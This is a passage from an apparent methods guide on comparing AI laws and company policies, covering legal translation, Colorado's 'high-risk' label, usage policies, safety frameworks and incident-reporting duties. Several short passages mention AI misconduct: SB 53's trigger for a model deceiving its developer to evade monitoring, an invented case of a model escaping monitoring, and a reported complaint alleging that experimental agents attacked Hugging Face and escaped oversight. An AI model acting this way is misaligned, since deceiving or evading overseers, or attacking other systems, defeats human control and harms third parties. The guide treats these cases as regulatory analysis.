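When the language versions of an EU law differ, judges compare them and look to the law's purpose. *Stauder v City of Ulm* (1969) concerned a scheme that let people on welfare buy cheap butter with a coupon. The German version required the coupon to show the buyer's name, while other versions only required it to refer to the person concerned. A German recipient objected to revealing his name to shopkeepers. The Court of Justice adopted the less intrusive meaning because it was enough to achieve the scheme's purpose. Someone who had read only the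 German text would have reported a duty that EU law did not impose.

The Court added in *CILFIT* (1982) that terms in EU law have their own meaning, which may differ from the meaning of the same word in national law. In the German text of the AI Act, for example, "deployer" is *Betreiber*, which a dictionary will usually translate back as "operator". But the English version uses "operator" as a separate term that also covers providers, importers and distributors, and the German for that wider group is *Akteur*. A researcher who translated the German text without checking the English version could easily assign a deployer's duties to an importer.

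Like the Chinese *ānquán*, the German *Sicherheit* can mean either safety or security. But a reader of the German version of the EU AI Act can check the English or any of the other 22 versions, all of which count as law. A second translation of a Chinese standard shows how another translator read the text, but it adds no evidence of what the drafters enacted.

Equal authenticity does not remove differences in practice. National authorities enforce much of the Act, and a German official and a Greek one may interpret an "appropriate" level of accuracy differently. A court they share can eventually decide between them, but no court can do this for the EU and China, or for the EU and Colorado.

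### "High-risk" in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI law uses the terms "high-risk" and "deployer", which almost certainly came from the EU. The terms changed meaning in Colorado's law, but people who have read the EU's AI Act in English can easily miss this because they need no translation.

This comparison applies only to the 2024 wording, because legislators have kept reconsidering the law. The current text may not contain the term "high-risk".

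In Colorado's 2024 text, a high-risk system is one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a consumer. Such decisions concern education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The EU's high-risk class includes safety components of certain products and many uses in policing, border control and critical infrastructure, which Colorado's list leaves out. But the EU's Annex III does not list software that helps a private landlord choose tenants, which is high-risk in Colorado.

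The two laws also address different risks. The EU's high-risk duties are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights in general. Colorado's central duty is to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Suppose a CV-sorting tool is equally inaccurate for applicants of every sex, race and age. It could breach the EU duty to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, but it might still comply with Colorado's central duty because it treats all groups alike.

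| | EU AI Act | Colorado, 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a system high-risk | Its role in a regulated product, or a use listed in Annex III | Its part in a consequential decision |
| Main concern | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Discrimination |
| Before sale | Conformity assessment | No equivalent |
| Person affected by a decision | Can ask for an explanation in many cases | Can get reasons, correct data and appeal against an adverse decision |
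| Enforcer | Mainly national market surveillance authorities | State attorney general |

Colorado took the label "high-risk" from a product-safety law and applied it in a law closer to anti-discrimination law. This makes sense in a country with a long history of discrimination lawsuits and no general system for certifying software before sale. A single "high-risk" category would therefore combine two laws that both apply the label to CV-sorting software but address different problems with it.

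### Can a rule keep its meaning when it moves?

Comparatists had debated cases like this for decades before Colorado passed its law. Alan Watson, a Scottish legal historian, argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that law changes mainly through borrowing. Much of continental Europe adopted Roman private law many centuries after the society that produced it had disappeared. Watson thought that lawyers borrow because it is easier than inventing a rule and a respected foreign model lends authority. If rules were closely tied to the society that made them, borrowing on this scale would be hard to explain.

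Pierre Legrand, who rejects functional comparison on cultural grounds, attacked this view in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997). He argued that a rule consists of words and the meaning people give them. That meaning depends on assumptions that lawyers absorb from their legal culture, mostly without noticing. In his view, only "a meaningless form of words" can move between jurisdictions, because lawyers with other assumptions interpret the words differently and so produce a different rule.

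Watson replied in 2000 that he had never claimed otherwise about meaning. He had already accepted in 1974 that a borrowed rule may work differently in its new home. He claimed that borrowing happens constantly and that historians can trace it. The disagreement is therefore largely about what counts as "the same rule". Colorado borrowed a rule from the EU if the wording is enough, but if a rule includes how people understand and apply it, Colorado borrowed only the wording.

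Legrand's argument implies that a comparison based on a shared "high-risk" category covers only the words. On Watson's account, the category is still useful as historical evidence that Colorado's drafters had probably read an EU text. Neither position supports the inference people usually want to draw, that the two jurisdictions require the same conduct.

Legrand's conclusion seems too strong for some rules. California and New York, for example, took the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations from Biden's 2023 order into their own laws. An engineer in either state would count the operations in much the same way. Crossing the threshold now leads to published safety frameworks instead of reports to the federal government, but the threshold itself kept its meaning fairly well. Quantities and deadlines probably keep their meaning across jurisdictions better than words that require judgement,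 such as "high-risk", "harmful" or "fair".

In 1998 the German scholar Gunther Teubner called borrowed rules "legal irritants" because they set off changes in the receiving system that nobody planned. His example was the duty of good faith, a familiar idea in German contract law, which an EU directive introduced into British consumer contracts. On this view, the effect of a borrowed rule appears only over time, so a researcher who codes the rule in the year of its adoption should expect to revisit the entry.

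### Working remedies

The simplest precaution is to keep the original term beside the English throughout, in characters and pinyin for Chinese. Coders can then see that "safety" in one row and "security" in another translate the same word. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* goes further and generally prints "safety/security" in the titles it translates.

When a term names an institution that the other legal system lacks, a paraphrase is safer than that system's closest term. The paraphrase should describe what someone has to do and what officials can do in response. The European Union's drafting manual gives similar advice on the French concept of *faute*. Paraphrases are awkward in a table, but a short label with the full paraphrase in a note works well enough.

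Two translators should work separately and then compare their versions. Each disagreement marks a place where a coder might go wrong, which makes it more useful than an average of the two versions. Back-translation, in which a second person translates the English back into the original language, is a poor substitute. Both "safety" and "security" translate into Chinese as *ānquán*, so the back-translation would match the original whichever word the first translator had picked. A language model can serve as one of the translators if the researcher asks it to list alternatives, but two models may well repeat the same published translation.

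A local lawyer can help most with official practice, if the questions are practical. Asking what happens to a company that launches without filing, how long the regulator takes, and whether it ever turns anyone down is more useful than asking what *bèi'àn* means, which may only get a dictionary answer. The researcher should ask for an example and a date, because a lawyer's general impression may be a few years old.

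The final step is to record what the translation lost. Murphy's *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary* is a good model. Each entry has the Chinese term, the chosen English, any alternatives, a note, the pinyin and the date of the last change, and Murphy marks some translations as tentative. A legal comparison needs two more fields, one for the category the term might wrongly suggest and one for what the English leaves out.

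| Original term | Working paraphrase | Category it might wrongly suggest | What the English leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全 (*ānquán*) | Protection from accidents, attacks and political threats, as the document lists them | Cybersecurity | The single idea behind all three |
| 备案 (*bèi'àn*) | Filing, with official review before launch for public chatbots | Transparency | The formal difference from a licence |
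| 舆论属性或者社会动员能力 | Services through which people can voice opinions or be moved to act together | Public disorder | Officials' freedom to decide who is covered |
| "High-risk", Colorado 2024 | AI that plays a substantial part in listed decisions about consumers | Product safety | Nothing in the wording, but the EU's meaning does not apply |

Even a small word may need such an entry. TC260 applies its standard to services offered to the public 境内 (*jìngnèi*), which CSET translates as "within" the People's Republic of China. The translators explain in a note that the word refers only to mainland China. A chatbot offered solely in Hong Kong is therefore outside the standard, and training data from Hong Kong or Taiwan counts as "foreign", or 境外 (*jìngwài*). Without the note, a compliance officer in Hong Kong could reasonably conclude that the standard covers the chatbot and that the data is domestic.

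## Placing company policies beside law

AIR 2024 puts a company's ban on harassment in the same category as a government's rule against it. But the company's ban applies to its customers, and the company can waive it for any of them. Most AI laws instead place duties on the companies that build models or the businesses that use them.

### A usage policy binds the customer

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), its contract with individual users outside Europe, require users to follow the company's usage policies. OpenAI can suspend or close the account of anyone it finds in breach, and the user can appeal to its support team. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* adds milder sanctions, such as a warning or slower service. The policy also applies to people who use other companies' products built on Anthropic's Claude models. Many of these people have probably never made an agreement with Anthropic, so in practice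 it may have to enforce the policy through the business that serves them.

These contracts give victims few rights. If a customer uses ChatGPT to harass someone, that person generally can't sue for breach of the usage policy, because they aren't a party to it. The only outsiders OpenAI expressly gives rights to are its affiliates, suppliers, licensors and distributors, who benefit from its limits on liability.

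Companies can also make private exceptions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, allow case-by-case exceptions for approved partners, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for some government customers. The public text doesn't show who has such an exception. The text also changes often. OpenAI's changelog lists 14 entries since February 2021.

### Three kinds of company text

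Usage policies are the most familiar company texts, but comparisons often also include frontier safety frameworks and model behaviour specifications, which describe how a company wants its model to respond.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a specification of this sort. The company last updated it in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). It consists mostly of instructions to the model, each with a level of authority. "Root" rules apply whatever anyone asks, but context can override "guidelines". For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

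Anthropic calls its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), voluntary. The July 2026 version sets capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, and describes the safeguards Anthropic plans for each. It also recommends measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published its first in 2023.

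| | Usage policy | Behaviour specification | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current example | OpenAI's usage policies | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Whom it instructs | Customers and users | The model | The company |
| On biological weapons | Don't use the service to develop them | Don't help anyone create them | Assess whether the model could help, and plan safeguards |
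| After a breach | The company may close the account | The company adjusts the model or the text | Usually only public criticism, unless a law adds a penalty |

A coder could tick "biological weapons" for all three, although the texts give different instructions to different parties. Coding the specification takes particular care because users can switch off many of its rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the model should generally set aside a default against abuse when a user asks it to "roast" them. AIR 2024 lists insults under harassment, so a coder might record that default as a ban. OpenAI also describes the specification as a target that its models don't yet fully meet, so it is poor evidence of how they behave.

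*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* leaves out safety frameworks, the Model Spec, and other standards, many of which describe a safe system without naming specific risks. Its findings about "company policies" are therefore about what companies tell their customers.

### What the policies had in common

The team grouped the 16 company documents into 13 sets and checked each against the 45 level-3 categories. A category that a policy mentioned without elaboration counted as half. Four categories appeared in every set:

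- Unauthorized Privacy Violations
- Types of Sensitive Data
- Other Unlawful/Criminal Activities
- Harassment

Three more were missing from only one set each: Celebrating Suffering, Monetized Sexual Content and Child Sexual Abuse Content.

The policies agree less than this suggests, because the first two categories are the two halves of privacy and the third can be little more than an instruction to obey the law. The counts also conflict, since three of the four universal categories belong to the legal and rights group, but the AIR 2024 paper reports that DeepSeek's model licence explicitly refers to only two categories in that group.

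Policies marked as covering the same category often forbid different things. Under the category "Celebrating Suffering", Cohere barred belittling victims, Mistral barred denial of well-documented atrocities such as the Holocaust, and DeepSeek and Baidu barred "whitewashing" wars of aggression. Mistral is based in France, where Holocaust denial has been a crime since 1990, so its rule may reflect French law more than any industry consensus. On harassment, no policy covered more than six of the 11 subcategories.

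Drafting style affects company totals as well as government ones. Mistral had no specific bans on societal risks and relied on a broad ban on illegal content. That ban would cover fraud and much defamation, but Mistral gets almost no credit for it in the societal group. DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered over 70% of the level-3 categories, partly because they wrote longer lists.

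Four of the categories appear only in DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies: Offensive Language, Disrupting Social Order, Unfair Market Practices and Fraudulent Schemes. Their coverage of Disrupting Social Order is good evidence that Chinese law shaped their terms. The result for Fraudulent Schemes is odd, because the paper itself discusses fraud provisions in OpenAI's policy. AIR 2024 has more than one category for fraud, and the Chinese companies may just have used wording that matched this one.

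Some of these findings are now out of date. Stability AI is no longer the only company to name non-consensual nudity, since OpenAI and Anthropic now ban non-consensual intimate content. No company covered workers in 2024, but Anthropic now does in part, by requiring a qualified person to review AI recommendations that set someone's shifts or pay, or that lead to dismissal.

### DeepSeek, Baidu and the 90% match

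AIR 2024 also compared the terms of DeepSeek and Baidu with China's measures on generative AI. It found 20 categories in the measures and reported that each company covered "more than 90%" of them. However, it names two categories that neither company mentioned, which would make the figure exactly 90%. Half marks for some categories might explain the difference.

Those two categories, Autonomous Unsafe Operation of Systems and Advice in Heavily Regulated Industries, may not belong in the comparison. The paper supports them with a passage on automated control, medical information and psychological counselling, but that passage appears to come from the appendix to a separate document, the Basic Security Requirements. Without that passage, the terms might match the measures completely.

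Even a complete match would be little evidence that Chinese law shaped a company's policy, because the comparison has no baseline. A policy that covers 70% of all 45 categories would cover about 14 of 20 chosen at random. Scoring a company that doesn't operate in China, such as Anthropic, against the same 20 categories would have provided a baseline. If Anthropic had reached 80%, a score of 90% for DeepSeek would be unremarkable.

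Chinese law also gives companies a direct reason to repeat its list of banned content. The measures require providers to sign a service agreement with registered users, and to warn, restrict or cut off those who use the service to break the law. The natural way to draft this agreement is to copy the prohibitions. A company that did only that would score as well as one that spent heavily on filters.

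The paper warns that coverage "does not indicate the direct efforts of each company" to reduce risk. It adds that broader coverage isn't always better, since some of the Chinese categories amount to censorship. It discusses the two missing categories by citing disclaimers that make users "bear all risks" of the service. This suggests that the terms may serve partly to shift liability, which is plausible but not unique to China. OpenAI's users also rely on output at their "sole risk". OpenAI generally caps its liability at the greater of $100 or a year's fees, and it requires business users to cover its losses if their use leads a third party to sue.

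Terms like these can shift the cost of a private lawsuit, within legal limits, but they can't change the duties a provider owes its regulator, which isn't a party to the contract. If DeepSeek's model produces banned content, DeepSeek still has a duty to stop it, even if a clause holds the user responsible.

Enforcement would be better evidence of effort. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes automated classifiers, human review and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal material. Figures on how many violations these methods catch and miss would be more informative still. For models that people download and run themselves, enforcement may barely exist. AIR 2024 points out that their developers have no platform through which to act against most users.

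### Do companies prohibit more than governments regulate?

AIR 2024 concludes that companies list more risk categories in their policies than the EU, the United States and China do in their regulations. Together, the companies covered 44 of the 45 level-3 categories, while no government covered more than 23. The team infers that governments may be able to add requirements without increasing the compliance burden on some companies.

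A new law could be expensive for a company that already bans the same conduct, because the company's policy binds its customers and the law would bind the company itself. A company can ban its customers from writing malware by adding a line to its terms. A law that made the company prevent malware would require it to test models, monitor use and keep records, and having the ban doesn't mean it has done any of this work.

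The government total also leaves out most general law. Hacking is a crime under the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, national laws that implement a 2013 EU directive, and China's Criminal Law, but the team's sources included none of these. They also left out most law on fraud, threats and child abuse, all of which company policies cover. Much of the apparent gap therefore comes from company rules that forbid customers from doing things that were already illegal.

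Some company bans come directly from AI law. OpenAI forbids social scoring, building facial recognition databases without consent, and inferring emotions at work or in education except for medical or safety reasons. These rules closely follow the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act. According to its changelog, OpenAI clarified its "prohibitions under applicable laws" on 29 January 2025, four days before the Article 5 bans began to apply, which suggests that the company was preparing for them. Such clauses are not evidence that companies go further than governments, because the companies took them from the law.

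Company policies are stricter than the law on some points. Anthropic bans emotion recognition in every setting, except for medical and safety reasons, which goes further than the AI Act. A customer could lawfully build an emotion reader for shops in the EU if it met the Act's high-risk duties, but Anthropic's policy would not allow it to use Claude. Anthropic also bans erotic chats, and OpenAI bans political campaigning, though both are broadly lawful for adults in the EU and the United States.

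Not every extra ban protects the public. Both companies restrict customers from using their models' output to train other models. OpenAI says this is for safety, because training can transfer capabilities without the safeguards, but the rule also protects its business from competitors. Counting prohibitions gives this rule the same weight as a ban on weapons.

Usage policies also leave out most of what AI laws require of providers, such as technical documentation, incident reports and assessments before sale. A company has little reason to put its own duties in a contract meant to control its customers. Companies prohibit more uses than AI-specific laws do, but this doesn't show whether policies or laws demand more of developers.

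### How a company text gains legal effect

Law has influenced company policy, but safety frameworks show that company policy can also influence law. Companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, and legislators then made them compulsory.

California's SB 53 is the clearest example. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. If it breaks its own framework, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to recover. The statute lists ten subjects the framework must address, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside assessors, but mostly leaves the company to decide what to promise on each.

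This gives the company's promises legal force but may also encourage it to promise less. A developer with a demanding framework risks a penalty for conduct that would be lawful for a competitor with a vaguer one. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The publication requirement prevents the company from abandoning a promise quietly, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

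Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. They also differ in the risks they cover. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, none of which has its own threshold in the voluntary policy. The voluntary policy has a threshold for AI that automates research, which Anthropic doesn't list among the compliance framework's risks.

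Even "catastrophic risk" means different things in SB 53 and in Anthropic's voluntary policy. SB 53 defines it as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. In the voluntary policy, Anthropic uses the term for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition. A researcher who mistook the voluntary policy for the one that SB 53 enforces would get both the risks and the legal force wrong.

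However, the voluntary policy is partly subject to the law. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, wherever the statements appear, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators added this exception to the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

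SB 53 regulates usage policies more lightly. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish any general restrictions on the model's use, but the statute doesn't require the developer to set any.

Consumer law provides another route to enforcing company policies, without an AI statute. The US Federal Trade Commission has for decades treated a company's breach of its own privacy policy as a deceptive practice, and the same reasoning could apply to a safety promise. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader that has announced it is bound by a code of conduct can mislead consumers by breaking a firm and verifiable commitment in that code. Whether one company's own framework counts as such a code is uncertain, but the directive's general ban on misleading statements could still apply.

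California is now testing this route. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The case concerns a July attack by OpenAI's experimental agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during testing, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If the state wins on the assurances, a company's public statements about its safety practices could cost it money even if they are not part of a contract or framework.

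The wording of a company text therefore matters. Anthropic writes that it "cannot make guarantees" about meeting some of its own standards, and describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments". A deception claim would be harder to base on those statements than on OpenAI's commitment never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. Researchers coding these texts should record whether each sentence is a promise, a forecast or an aim.

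### When a policy can share a category with a law

If a table shows only which subjects each text mentions, a company policy can share any category with a law. If the table is meant to support a stronger claim, the two should share a category only when they require the same person to do, or not do, the same thing. Otherwise the policy should have its own column. Even when a policy clause matches a law, it should be labeled as a contract term and left out of any count of legal rules.

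As an exception, a framework that a statute enforces can go in the law column, with the statute cited as the source of its legal force. The table shows how the rule applies to six company texts.

| Company text | Nearest law | Same person and act? | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ban on inferring race or religion from biometric data | AI Act's ban on much the same practice | Yes, for a customer that builds or uses such a system | Shared category |
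| Anthropic's ban on emotion recognition | AI Act's ban at work and in education | Only in those settings | Shared there, own column elsewhere |
| DeepSeek's ban on users producing subversive content | Provider's duty in China to stop such content | No, the person differs | Own column |
| OpenAI's instructions in the Model Spec | AI Act's duties on providers | No, they instruct a model | Own column |
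| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | SB 53's duty to follow a published framework | No, Anthropic complies through another document | Own column |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | The same duty | Yes | Law column, citing SB 53 |

Whether a company's policy matches a law can depend on which article the researcher picks. China's measures also forbid users to generate subversive content, and DeepSeek's ban matches that rule. The table should therefore cite the article and the contract clause, since "China's generative AI measures" and "DeepSeek's terms" are too broad to show whether the two match.

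## Coding rules into shared categories and checking the result

Two rules can share the label "incident reporting" but require different people to do different things. A coder can detect the difference only by splitting each rule into parts before giving it a category. Eight parts are enough for most AI rules. The table splits Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, which bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, into these parts.

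| Field | Question | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Who has the duty? | Anyone who markets such a system or uses it professionally |
| Conduct | What activity does the rule regulate? | Selling, introducing or using an AI system |
| Trigger | Which facts bring the duty into play? | The system exploits someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, materially distorts their behaviour, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
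| Protected interest | What does the rule protect? | People's free choice, and their safety and finances |
| Duty | What must the addressee do or avoid? | Not market or use the system |
| Exceptions | Which cases does the rule leave out? | None in the provision, but recital 29 spares lawful medical treatment and ordinary advertising |
| Legal force | How does the text bind? | Level 5, since February 2025 |
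| Remedy | What follows a breach? | For most companies, a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Coders most often confuse the regulated conduct with the duty imposed. In a rule about CV-sorting software, for example, the conduct is sorting CVs, but the duty may be to keep records. Identifying the protected interest usually takes some interpretation, so the coder should cite the article or recital that supports it.

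*SCITUS*, a mapping of Canadian AI rules (Etemad, 2026), uses a simpler scheme. It records what each rule requires, when it applies, who must comply, by what date and how officials enforce it. That is enough for a compliance checklist, but not for telling apart two rules that require similar paperwork for different reasons.

### A ban filed under hate speech

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* wrongly places the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities in the category "Perpetuating Harmful Beliefs", under "Hate/Toxicity", and wrongly lists it among the AI Act's "high-risk" categories.

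The ban protects people from manipulation, regardless of what a system's output says about them. A betting app that used a customer's debts to keep them gambling could breach it without producing any hateful content. A program that wrote racist jokes would fit the AIR 2024 category, but it would breach Article 5(1)(b) only if it also exploited someone's vulnerability, distorted their behaviour and was likely to cause them significant harm. The words "age" and "disability" may have misled the coders, because both also appear in their list of protected characteristics under discrimination rules.

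Labeling these systems "high-risk" misstates the duty, because Article 5 bans them outright. A chart in AIR 2024 titled "High-risk and unacceptable risk categories" groups the two classes without marking which is which.

The first error also hides a possible match. AIR 2024 reports that American and Chinese regulations do not discuss this risk, but one of its own sources, China's measures on recommendation algorithms, forbids providers to use their algorithms to get minors addicted to the internet. Someone looking for counterparts under "Hate/Toxicity" would have no reason to check those measures.

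### Five links between two rules

Once the fields are complete, the coder can record how two rules relate. The simplest way is to ask which cases each one covers.

- **Equivalent:** both rules cover the same cases.
- **Broader:** the first rule covers every case that the second covers, and others besides.
- **Narrower:** the second rule covers every case that the first covers, and others besides.
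- **Overlapping:** the rules share some cases, but each also covers cases that the other does not.
- **No counterpart:** a documented search found no rule that covers any of the same cases.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends much the same relations, borrowed from set theory, for mapping security standards to one another.

A single link for the whole rule can still mislead, so it helps to record one for each field. The Chinese rule on internet addiction is narrower than Article 5(1)(b) because it protects only minors, but broader because it does not require the harm to be significant, so overall the two rules overlap.

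A "no counterpart" entry needs the most evidence, because a poor search produces the same blank cell as a missing law. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) set a good standard in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which covers places with no frontier developer of their own, from Kenya to the EU. They recorded a "confirmed absence" only after searching every class of source and showing the results to an outside expert. Otherwise they marked the coverage as uncertain. Of their 105 records on incident reporting, 78 are confirmed absences.

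*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in scoring national policies. A policy gets the lowest score only if the search supports the conclusion that the provision doesn't exist. If the evidence is missing, the item is "not scorable".

### Incident reporting in four texts

California, New York, the EU and China all have texts with provisions for companies to report serious incidents. Each would get a tick in a table of risk categories.

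| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU general-purpose AI code | China's cybersecurity incident measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 | Since November 2025 |
| Addressee | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Network operators, with or without AI |
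| Trigger | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Largely the same four kinds | A model's part in a death, other serious harm, a breach of fundamental rights, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious cybersecurity breach | Harm to a network, its data or its services, above a set size |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Usually 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
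| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office | Usually the provincial internet regulator |
| Legal force | 5 | 5 from 2027 | 4 | 5 |
| Remedy | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Fines under the AI Act, not the code | Penalties under other laws |

California's triggers are narrower than the ordinary meaning of "incident". The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, but only if it causes death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during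 a test designed to provoke it.

China's thresholds are based on the size of the damage, regardless of whether an AI system caused the incident. For example, an incident meets them if it exposes the personal data of a million people or causes a direct loss of five million yuan.

Running a few invented cases through all four texts shows how little the shared label reveals.

| Case | California | New York | EU code | China |
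|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | No report | 5 days | 4 hours, if the loss is large enough |
| A chatbot's advice contributes to one user's death | No report | No report | 10 days | No report |
| In ordinary use, a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days | 72 hours | Usually no incident report | No report |
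| Agents in a security test break into another company's network, and nobody is hurt | Probably no report | Probably no report | 5 days | The company that was attacked reports, if the damage is large enough |

None of the four cases requires a report under every text. In a more extreme case, where a model disabled a power grid and more than 50 people died, all four texts would probably require one, although in China the duty would fall on the grid operator. California and the EU should therefore be coded as "overlapping", and so should California and China, though they have far fewer cases in common.

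The California and New York rules are the most similar. New York's legislators largely adopted California's triggers when they amended their law in 2026, so the trigger field is nearly equivalent. New York's addressee field is narrower, because California also covers frontier developers with less revenue. New York's deadline is 3 days and California's ordinary deadline is 15, so a developer that planned around California's could be 12 days late in New York, while meeting New York's would satisfy both.

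The version of the text also matters. The New York bill as passed in 2025 had broader triggers, which could include the theft of a model's weights without any injury. A coder who used that version would get the first case wrong.

Schwab and colleagues propose a useful test of whether a reporting duty can work in practice. The duty needs a body to receive the report (the "addressee"), a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third covers generative AI in Brazil's courts.

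For general-purpose models, the EU's reporting duty is split between two texts. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to report "without undue delay" and carries fines, but only the code sets a deadline in days, and it carries no fines. A coder who records only one of the texts will miss either the deadline or the penalty.

California's law has a similar gap. Its reporting duty covers every frontier developer, but the civil penalty applies only to large ones, so a smaller company has a duty with no stated penalty. This is easy to overlook because the two provisions are in different sections.

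The third case also shows a problem with searching for incident duties by name. Schwab and colleagues explain that the EU code treats a near miss mainly as a reason to update a company's safety framework or its report on the model. The AI Office may therefore learn about the deception, but from a different document and only if the provider judges it important enough.

### How specific should a category be?

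The number of texts that fit a category depends on how the category is worded. All four texts above fit "incident reporting". Three fit "AI developers report serious incidents", since China's measures are about networks. Two fit "AI developers report a model that deceives them, even before any harm", and only New York's still fits if a 72-hour deadline is added. An author could therefore make the laws appear to agree or disagree by choosing the wording of the category, while quoting every law accurately.

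Etemad recommends a level of detail between the wording of particular laws, which makes it hard to see what they have in common, and broad principles, which are too vague to act on. His example is a requirement to establish an AI governance committee. This is sensible advice for a company writing internal controls. It also suits the framework, which Etemad's own company publishes and which is designed to let one control satisfy several jurisdictions.

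He extracts 127 requirements from federal rules and those of four provinces, and finds 23 that overlap and only two potential conflicts. The result is hard to interpret because the rules often bind different people. The federal directive on automated decisions covers federal institutions, Ontario's law covers public bodies and Quebec's covers private companies. Of their three duties to explain automated decisions, only Quebec's applies to a Montreal retailer.

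Neither of the two conflicts meets a strict definition, under which rules conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. In the first, a federal rule calls for outside reviewers while Ontario emphasises internal governance, but an organisation can have both. In the second, Quebec's rules for low-impact systems may be stricter than the federal directive, but an organisation can satisfy both by following the stricter rule.

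Quebec's law requires "accuracy", a word many coders would misread. Etemad is careful to explain that it means personal information must be correct and up to date, not that a model's predictions must be right. Yet the framework later lists this duty under "Valid and Reliable", beside tests of whether systems work properly, so the distinction appears only in the notes.

Adding up the counts for each group can also reveal coding problems. Etemad gives the federal total as 47 requirements, but the seven groups contain 13, 11, 9, 8, 5, 4 and 7, which add up to 57. Some requirements may belong to two groups, but without a published list that marks them, readers cannot tell whether the difference comes from double counting or a mistake.

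Schwab and colleagues compare rules at a finer level and find only partial convergence. Sixteen of their 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of four broad areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and the details vary widely. On loss of control over AI, for example, one Australian state limits self-replication and calls for a real-time off switch, India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU code sets out when developers should not proceed.

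They acknowledge that their categories are slanted toward the EU. They built the scheme partly from the AI Act and then used it to assess every jurisdiction, including the EU, so the EU's nearly complete coverage partly reflects their choice of categories. They also created one record per section of a document by default, so one duty spread over three sections can produce three records. They therefore warn that counts measure the amount of text, not the strength of the obligations.

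Large datasets make these choices easy to miss. AGORA, for example, labels TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) as "enacted" although it is voluntary, so a search for enacted documents returns it alongside statutes. A second editor had not yet checked any of the record's ten risk tags or 18 governance strategy tags. A researcher can use such tags to find documents, but should read the provisions before counting anything.

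The framework also shows why a coder must read the text under its headings. An American engineer would expect a section on "supply chain security" to cover malicious code in a software package. TC260 instead warns that certain countries may use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. Coding both as "supply chain" would put a technical problem and a complaint about foreign trade policy in the same category.

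### What word counts can measure

Some comparisons count words instead of coding rules. This method takes little effort, and any computer can repeat it. It is useful for a few things: showing which subjects get the most attention in a text, how the vocabulary changed between drafts, and where one legislature copied another.

Word counts need to be adjusted for the length of each law. If one law mentions "safety" 90 times in 90,000 words and another mentions it 30 times in 9,000 words, the second uses the word more than three times as often. For Chinese laws read in translation, the count also depends on the translator's choice of words.

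Counting words like "must" and "should" is a poor way to measure how strictly a country regulates AI. Schwab and colleagues found 94 provisions phrased as requirements, and most of them were outside binding law. Japan's procurement guideline for generative AI, for instance, uses the language of requirements without creating a legally enforceable duty.

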